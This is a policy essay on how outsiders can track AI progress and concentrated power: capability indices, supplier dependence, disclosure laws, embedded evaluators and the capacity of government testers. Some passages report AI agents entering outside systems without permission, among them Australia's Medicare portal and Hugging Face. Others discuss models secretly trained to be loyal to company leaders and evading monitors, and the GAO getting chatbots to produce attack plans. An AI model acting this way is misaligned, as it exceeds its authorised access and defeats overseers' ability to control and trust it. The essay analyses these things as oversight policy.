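Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capabilities index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year. The table shows how many points a three-month lead equals at that pace and at two faster ones.

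| Pace | Points per year | Three-month lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend since September 2024 | 14 | 3.5 | Measured |
| Recent trend at Anthropic | 29 | about 7.3 | Measured on Anthropic's version of the index |
| Seven times Epoch AI's trend | 98 | 24.5 | Assumed |

The middle row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which replotted METR's data on Anthropic. A lead of 24.5 points would be slightly larger than the 22-point gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 127, and its later reasoning model o3, which scores 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The comparison is loose because the scale's spacing depends on a statistical model, and ten points near the top may not represent the same improvement as ten points lower down.

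The assumption that the lead stays at three months matters as much as the assumed pace. Rivals also have AI, and if faster research let them catch up seven times faster, the delay would shrink from three months to about 13 days and the lead would stay at 3.5 points. Delays that depend on research effort might shrink like this, but delays that depend on building power stations and chip factories probably wouldn't. Cotra's argument is therefore most worrying when the leader also has more computing power, or when only the leader has the AI that speeds up research. In the second case, its lead in months would also grow.

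### What METR found about pretraining loss

The factor of seven resembles a finding METR published in November 2026, and it is easy to read too much into the resemblance.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes using this measure to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 60% chance would have a loss of 0.51.

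*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. This is good evidence that OpenAI got much better at pretraining, or at least at pretraining models to predict code like its own.

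The sevenfold multiple is not evidence that capability is rising seven times as fast. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, despite the 22 points between them. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The earlier slope was close to zero during a period of rapid progress, so dividing by it produces a large multiple.

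The capability indices have not shown a matching break. To explain this mismatch, METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use extra output to work through a problem (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

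Even if the jump is real, it may not continue. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power all at once. This explanation fits the timing well and doesn't depend on AI doing AI research. If the jump was a one-off catch-up, the figure of seven would be useless for forecasting.

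Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, so outsiders can now see that loss is falling at both companies. But they can't tell from the curves which company is ahead, because developers split text into tokens differently and use different test data. To compare the companies, an outside tester would need to run both models on the same unseen text and measure the loss per character. Even then, the result would leave out the effects of reinforcement learning.

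### Is the leader's advantage feeding itself?

An assessor would also want to know why progress is speeding up. The leader's advantage may be temporary if the cause is a technique that rivals can copy, but it could compound if the leader's AI is doing the research.

METR studied this directly at Anthropic and estimated that progress on Anthropic's version of the index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence. Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

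Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's estimate that AI was responsible for 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour, progress becomes 46% faster. If the company also doubles the computing power it uses for experiments, progress becomes twice as fast. Since a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more computing power, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

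An even less alarming reading is that two companies have each doubled their pace once, rather than one leader continuing to accelerate. Epoch AI found that frontier progress had already sped up by about 90% in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that this was really a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and might be the result of adopting the same technique later. Davidson disagrees and, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), treats METR's findings as moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion is more likely.

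The figure of 1.9 describes the present better than the figure of seven. At 1.9, a three-month lead is worth roughly 7 points, which is twice as much as at Epoch AI's trend but hardly enough to overpower a state. This estimate could soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

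### Dependence on one supplier

A government could face a competitive AI market and still depend on one company. Each supplier's share of the government's AI spending is a poor measure of this dependence, though it is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a government uses AI for ten services that cost the same, and one company supplies only the system that pays soldiers. That company receives 10% of the spending. If replacing it would take two years, while the other nine services could change supplier in a week, it has more leverage over the government than all the other suppliers combined.

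A better measure is how long each essential service would need to change supplier, and whether anyone has tried to do it. An assessor also has to check which developer's model each contractor uses. A procurement database may list three contractors as separate suppliers when they all run the same model, and a failure in that model could disrupt all three at once.

Hadshar adds a difficulty that grows with a provider's capability lead. If one provider is far ahead, its own systems may be the only ones able to vet what it sells to the army. A count of outside audits would look reassuring even if the auditors relied on that provider's AI, so an assessor would also need to ask which AI they used.

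Dependence runs in both directions. A developer that needs export licences, government contracts and protection from foreign spies may have little choice but to obey the government. When a government depends heavily on one supplier, the assessor therefore has to work out which side has more leverage by finding out which could manage longer without the other.

### Public revenue and the resource curse

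Political scientists have for decades studied a similar dependence called the resource curse, the tendency of countries that live off oil or minerals to be governed badly. A 2024 research review in The India Forum reports that reliance on oil revenue makes autocracies more durable, increases corruption, and is associated with the start of conflicts in low- and middle-income countries. The usual explanation is that a government with oil money doesn't need to tax people much, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand anything in return. Nusrat Molla of Princeton's Andlinger Center cites an estimate that tax revenue falls by 0.2% of GDP for each 1% of GDP earned from resources.

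The "intelligence curse" is the same loss of incentive in a government that depends on AI companies for revenue. The comparison with oil may understate the problem, because oil only adds a source of income, whereas AI could also make other work worthless. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) describes a related loop in which inequality gives elites more influence and weakens democracy, and a weaker democracy is less able to reduce inequality.

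Official figures broadly support the order of Hadshar's rough estimates of oil's share of state revenue, which are 30% in Norway (the standard counterexample to the resource curse), 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Saudi Arabia's finance ministry reported that oil brought in 757 billion of the state's 1,259 billion riyals in 2024, or 60%, while Kuwait's budgets put the share above 80%. So 70% is a fair middle value for the Gulf, though the share varies widely between states. Norway's share moves with energy prices and was well above its usual level in 2022, when gas was scarce. Equatorial Guinea's oil output has fallen far below its peak, so 90% may fit the boom years better than the present.

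Norway may have escaped the oil curse because it already had strong institutions, or because it never depended on oil so heavily. We can't tell which from oil's share of government revenue, partly because institutions affect that share. Suppose two countries each earn 30 from oil. One has an honest tax office and collects another 70, so its dependence is 30%. The other collects only 10, so its dependence is 75%. The second country looks more cursed by oil, but the two differ only in how much tax they collect. Norway also puts its oil income into a national fund and aims to spend only the expected return, a rule that a weaker state might not have kept.

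Other cases offer some evidence that institutions can withstand dependence on resource wealth. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner point out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource money helped them industrialise, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. They suggest that the political resource curse may exist only in some places, or only since the oil price rises of the 1970s. Venezuela is the most instructive case because it was democratic while heavily dependent on oil. Its democracy lasted about forty years and then broke down, which suggests that institutions can withstand dependence for a long time without being safe from it.

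None of these countries got nearly all its revenue from a source that also replaced its workers, so an early start in democracy offers hope but no guarantee. Governments also have motives unrelated to revenue. Qureshi pointed out to Hadshar that democracies let retired and unemployed people vote and mostly look after their interests. Hadshar agreed that such values matter but doubted they are robust, since most of the world does not live under them and AI could change people's beliefs quite quickly.

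The share of government revenue that comes from AI is harder to measure than the share that comes from oil. Adding up the taxes that AI companies pay may give a small total even when AI is important, because a fast-growing developer can make a loss. The total also leaves out most of the change in revenue, which comes from companies that use AI. If an insurer replaces half its staff with AI, its taxes on wages fall and its taxes on profits may rise, but the statistics still record both under insurance.

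The share of government revenue that comes from taxing people's work would be a more useful measure. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, but an assessor would have to subtract the income tax paid on investment gains. If the share from work fell for several years while total revenue kept rising, the government would be losing its financial reason to care whether citizens had jobs, regardless of which companies paid the taxes that made up the difference.

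## How outsiders find out what AI companies and governments are doing

Anyone can look up tax receipts and public test scores, but the facts that would give the earliest warning of concentrated power are mostly inside AI companies and government departments. The people who hold those facts often have reasons not to disclose them.

### What is hard to see from outside

An overseer would want to know which models a company has built but not released, and what its staff use them for. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that when METR studied Anthropic's pace of research, it found the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees especially useful. Someone who watches only product launches might think a company had paused when its staff had already spent months using its newest model to help build the next one.

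The overseer would also want to know how the company divides its computing power. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture looks the same whether the chips are serving customers or running thousands of copies of an unreleased model.

Outsiders have even more trouble finding out whose instructions a model follows. A developer can publish rules for its models' behaviour, but outsiders can't tell from them whether someone also trained a model to favour the chief executive or a head of state. To check, they would need the training data, the scoring rules and earlier versions of the model, and they might still miss a well-hidden loyalty.

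Government contracts are partly public. The US government lists most of its awards, with names and amounts, but leaves out classified work. The listings also rarely show who can change a model's instructions or switch it off.

### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This second requirement is one of the few legal duties anywhere that deals directly with internal deployment. The public doesn't see the summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records rules. Companies can also black out trade secrets in what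 they publish, as long as they explain why and keep the full text for five years.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition of an incident is so narrow that a company that secretly trained a model to obey a president would probably not have to report it.

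New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks, to oversee frontier developers.

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation. Developers of the models with the greatest risks must assess those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself, and fine companies that refuse. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to send the Commission a detailed report on each of these models and to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. Meta refused to sign when the code came out in 2025.

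However, the Act mostly covers models that a company puts on the European market. It excludes military and national security uses, along with most research and testing before a model goes on sale. A developer that kept its best model for itself might therefore have few obligations to the Commission. Under all of these laws, officials depend heavily on the company's own account of what it has built and what has gone wrong.

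### Government testers, and a testing framework nobody can read

The US testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies agree to hand over. Its UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also relies on agreements with companies, since Parliament has given it no power to demand a model. Both have been renamed. The UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in 2025. The US centre started as the AI Safety Institute and was still the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in April, when Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would become its director. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

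Government testing bodies can see things the public can't, including unreleased models and details of dangerous abilities that nobody should publish. But a company can refuse to take part, and the testers report to ministers, which is awkward if the worry is about the government itself. For example, a testing centre that found a model secretly loyal to the president would have to tell a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss.

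In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) argues that it works much like licensing, partly because the Commerce Department had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Kornbluh, a critic of the administration, calls the testing secret, voluntary and not rigorous enough.

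Some of this secrecy makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass if the test questions leaked. But officials could keep the questions secret and still say which companies have joined, how long the testers get and what happens when a model fails. Only the companies and the administration know what they have agreed, so everyone else has to rely on leaks or on what the two sides choose to reveal. An outsider can't tell whether a release was delayed because testers found a danger or because the government wanted something from the company.

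A 30-day window before release also comes too late for internal deployment. Kornbluh reports that a bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would require government-appointed testers to examine a model before its developer released it or used it widely in-house. This would close much of the gap, although the same government would still choose the testers.

### Whistleblowers, investors and auditors

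Staff are often the first to know. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic risk. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who finds a strange instruction while setting up a ministry's account may not qualify. California also protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but training a model to favour its maker may not be illegal. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

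Classified projects are harder for outsiders to learn about. An American who works on one can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who passes it to the head of the agency to send to the intelligence committees in Congress. The agency head can hold it back. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine, even though the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Congress got the complaint after the dispute became public.

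Securities filings have the advantage that lying in them is illegal. Anthropic had filed its registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) by late October, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In such a document, a company must disclose who holds large stakes in it, how it makes money and which risks could hurt investors. Risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 pages in a leaked draft, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). Kornbluh quotes the filing's warning that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

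That admission is remarkable but not very informative, because lawyers include such warnings to protect a company from lawsuits. An investor learns that something might go wrong, but not whether it already has. The company decides what is important enough to disclose, and it can black out contract terms that would help competitors. Companies that haven't sold shares or bonds to the public don't file these disclosures.

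Legislatures also have their own auditors. In November the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported to Congress that its investigators, posing as would-be attackers, had got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for serious attacks, each in under 12 hours. Kornbluh rightly cites this as evidence of weak safeguards. The GAO needed no special access because anyone can use these chatbots, but it has no general right to inspect an AI company's unreleased models.

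The GAO is better placed to look at the government's side. The law gives it access to federal agencies' records, including those on contracts and testing, and it can sue an agency that refuses. It sued in 2002 to find out whom Vice President Cheney's energy task force had met, but a judge dismissed the case because the head of the GAO lacked standing. Congress has since strengthened the law, but the president can still withhold some records. A determined administration could probably delay an audit for many months, which matters a lot if AI companies are doubling their pace.

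### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose access inside an AI company is similar to that of its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Some of the worst risks arise during internal deployment, often long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, has a stake in this argument because it was about to become an embedded assessor itself. The argument still holds, because testing a finished model can't show what the company did with it months earlier.

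Outside evaluators had been gaining access to AI companies for months, usually on the companies' terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR said it hadn't changed any conclusions because of this review, but added that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them, and told the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

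In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels. At the lowest, Anthropic decides what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish. At the second, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require them to remove information in agreed categories. Only METR is at the highest level, which gives it access like an employee's but the same publishing rights as the second level.

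OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ from one another and from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it can examine | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk team. Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture are off limits | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into them |
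| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking for models that try to subvert control. Selected models, training records and approved staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions. Apollo can't use what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including samples of the model at different stages and monitoring records | OpenAI's general rules on redaction and delay |
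| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings |

The biggest practical difference is how easily the assessors can find something they weren't looking for. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. That would probably make an employee with a serious complaint hesitate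 to contact Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't keep Altman's promise. Both claims seem right. The most serious restriction is that Transluce is banned from publishing about internal models, which outsiders know least about.

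OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. 春夏冬's account of Anthropic's terms lists no such right. A short delay to fix a security hole is reasonable, but any delay leaves less time to respond.

OpenAI's terms include some useful protections. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside management will see the evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. METR has a similar right at Anthropic.

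Because of this right, the public already knows that METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace, published on November 5, was heavily redacted. That assessment began in August, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, so it does not test the narrower terms announced in October.

The private material affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that in the private version of the same report, the company said the speedup could plausibly be above two. METR read that version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of this 113 days after July 15. If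 models improve twice as fast as they used to, they would have improved as much in those 113 days as they previously did in more than seven months.

No embedded assessor has the job of looking for concentrated power. Apollo will check whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions. If OpenAI's leaders had trained a model to be secretly loyal to them, it would be doing what its developer intended and could pass Apollo's check. METR also may not see much of what governments do with Anthropic's models, because its access excludes customer data.

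### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks because a bank knows much more about its own risks than anyone outside does. The comparison fairly describes METR's position and the reason for it. It also covers Anthropic's reason for withholding details of its models' architecture, which is that an examiner who also visits rival firms might accidentally reveal them.

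US law gives bank examiners powers that METR lacks. They can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop and can remove the executives responsible. METR can publish a report, but it can't force a company to change. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's people know Anthropic could throw them out, and that this will make them go easy on the company. Gyges also points to METR's social ties with AI company staff and to the free use of models that METR accepts in place of cash.

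Gyges, writing a month before Anthropic published its terms, calls the comparison a malicious lie, which goes well beyond the evidence. METR has not been especially lenient. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, although they concluded that risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, rather than because the safeguards were good. Industry funding doesn't by itself rule out independent review. American banks pay fees to the agency that examines them, but a bank, unlike an AI company, can't stop paying or choose another examiner when it dislikes the findings.

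Cotra (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026) thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI systems, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether one might try to escape human control. A bank examiner, by contrast, can compare a bank's capital with a required ratio. Legal powers wouldn't solve this lack of methods, so Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public so that others can argue about it. Redaction therefore does more harm in AI than in banking, where supervisors keep most of their findings confidential.

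Bank examiners have the legal powers that METR lacks, but even they can know too little to use them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 people inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank's London traders lost more than $6 billion. A Senate subcommittee later found that the bank had left important data out of its reports to the examiners.

Who gets the reports matters more. In September some 20 technology executives and investors met at the White House for a "morally binding" accord, which encourages AI companies to hire external auditors. The auditors would report to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg explained means each company's own board. Görgen points out that no public authority gets the findings. Evaluators can still go to lawmakers, as METR's president, Chris Painter, did in written testimony to the Senate on September 30. EconoTimes' *Anthropic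 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Until a government gives these evaluators powers of their own, their access depends on the companies' permission.

### AI agents in other people's systems

In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered outside computer systems without permission, often during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such cases involving its own agents between July and September. Görgen's timeline of the incidents at OpenAI relies on press reports, but it gives a good idea of how the news spread.

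An OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox. Days later the company published a list of incidents that left this one out. Australians heard about it from their prime minister later that month.

OpenAI took one to three months to notice the incident, then 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Even 10 days is longer than New York's coming 72-hour limit or the five-day limit in the EU's code, although neither rule was written for a case involving an Australian website. The company might not have had to report the incident under California's law, since nobody was hurt.

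A reporting deadline doesn't help when a company hasn't noticed the incident. OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the SEC in the middle of the year. OpenAI missed this, but researchers at Transluce, an outside nonprofit, found it, and the company confirmed it in late September. The Commerce Department hadn't uncovered the incident on its own website either, although it runs the federal testing centre.

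Months before agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI employees warned management that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Görgen. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) later supported their warning. When METR and Redwood Research began testing the monitoring system in the summer, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all. OpenAI says it now monitors every run of its most capable models.

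The warning therefore existed before the break-in, but it stayed with managers who had a reason to ignore it. If those employees could also have called a regulator with a duty to reply, someone might have acted before July.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

The companies were quicker to tell the government when they found something that affected national security. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the US government before the public. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch to newer encryption standards. Three days later the companies disclosed the weaknesses in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not name the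 algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

The order is hard to fault, because if the companies had published the details at once, criminals would have had them before banks could respond. But for some time, a few people at two companies and in one government knew about a weakness in systems that almost everyone uses, and no disclosure law obliged them to tell anyone else. The joint statement doesn't describe the timing in detail, so outsiders can't work out how long that was.

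The public also has little way to check the reassurance. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and saw no immediate threat. This lends the reassurance some support, but the agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA, but the companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

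The NSA protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, and an undisclosed weakness helps it intercept. Nothing public suggests that the agency wanted to exploit this one, and its warning to American networks is evidence that it didn't. To be certain, a legislature would need its own experts with access to the companies' findings. Otherwise it would have to take the word of the agency it oversees.

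## Whether officials can make sense of what they learn

If Anthropic and OpenAI gave Congress everything they know about the cryptographic weaknesses, most members still couldn't tell whether the danger was one year away or ten, and few have anyone on their staff who could. They would probably have to ask the companies or the NSA, which they were trying to oversee.

In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term "absorptive capacity" for an organisation's ability to recognise the value of new information, take it in and apply it. They used it to explain why some companies profit from other people's discoveries and others don't, and argued that it depends mostly on what an organisation already knows. This makes understanding hard to acquire quickly. An agency that has never tested an AI model will struggle to judge a test report or decide which experts to hire.

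What officials already know can also mislead them. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, describe an "analogy trap", in which policymakers treat AI as a kind of product, platform or infrastructure because they already have laws for those. Product-safety law mostly covers what a system does after it is sold, so an official trained in that tradition might read about a powerful unreleased model and see nothing to regulate. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes instead treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and companies. That seems a poor fit for concentrated power, where it matters most which people give the AI its orders.

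### Having enough possible responses

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It draws on the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. The law holds that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of things that can go wrong. A thermostat that can only turn on a heater can't cool a room during a heatwave, however accurately it measures the temperature.

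Suppose an AI company could cause four kinds of trouble: it could release an unsafe model, hide a model from testers, tie a ministry to an exclusive contract, or train a model to favour its maker. If the same response to two kinds of trouble always leads to two different results, then

kinds of result ≥ kinds of trouble ÷ kinds of response.

If a regulator faces four kinds of problem that each need a different response, but it can only impose a fine or a sales ban, it will get at least two kinds of result (4 ÷ 2), and at most one of them can be the result it wanted. With four suitable responses, it could get the right result every time.

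Ignorance limits how officials can respond, just as a lack of legal power does. Officials who can't distinguish a hidden loyalty from an ordinary bug will have to treat both the same way, however strong their legal powers. But a regulator doesn't need a separate power for everything a company might do. The power to suspend a contract until the company explains itself would cover many problems.

### Staff, budgets and pay

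The US testing centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts British funding at almost six times the American level. The ratios probably differ because some counts include a temporary loan, as the think tank IFP does in its estimate of about $15 million for the US centre in 2026.

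| Body | Staff | Money | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | About 30, judging by Transformer's comparison with the UK | $10 million a year, plus the loan | About $195,000 at the top of the ordinary federal scale |
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly 100 | £360 million in total, or around $80 million a year | Up to £145,000, except for senior leaders |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not testing models | Part of the European Commission's budget | From roughly €4,000 a month for technical staff on contracts, before allowances |
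| Anthropic | About 5,300 | Private investment and sales | AI companies offer some researchers packages worth millions of dollars |

The American budget would cover few staff. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $10 million would pay for 28 of them and no computing power. Doing everything the administration's own AI plan assigns to the centre would take $84 million, but the administration asked for $27 million for 2027. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year. In June, a House committee advanced his bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

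A public body can hire good people despite the pay gap. Many of the British institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* report in The Star. In April the institute published its findings on the Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it. By contrast, IFP found that the American agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks later. But even the British institute doesn't learn how companies train their best models, and it can't order them to change anything.

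The American centre also has a political problem that more money wouldn't solve. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The next director resigned within months, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

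The administration also stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June, according to Transformer. NIST, its parent institute, still posts the centre's draft guidance and an item about a Chinese model that came out in August. But when Congress asked about the missing reports, it was seeking information the government already had.

### Who explains AI to legislators

Congress used to have its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives split evenly between the parties. The office produced about 750 reports. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, which concluded that a near-perfect shield against nuclear missiles was too unlikely to guide national policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office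 had outside experts review it and stood by it. A testing centre would find it much harder to refuse such a request if the administration could dismiss its head at will.

A new Republican majority closed the office in 1995 to save money. Critics also thought it was slow, which was partly fair, since a major report could take more than a year. Near the end it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of $22 million a year, more than twice the testing centre's budget today, even before adjusting for inflation.

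No single body replaced the Office of Technology Assessment. The GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019, which has grown to more than 100 people, but the team covers topics ranging from vaccines to satellites. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings, and fellowships place a few technologists in members' offices. In 2019 a House committee proposed $6 million to reopen the old office, but the final budget left out the money. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could still reopen the office through an ordinary spending bill.

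A legislator without a technical adviser can ask a chatbot. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which tested models on Romanian bills, treats this as a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of delegating work to someone who knows more than you do. The legislator can't see whether training has biased the advice, and has to choose a model without knowing which is best.

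### How well chatbots persuade

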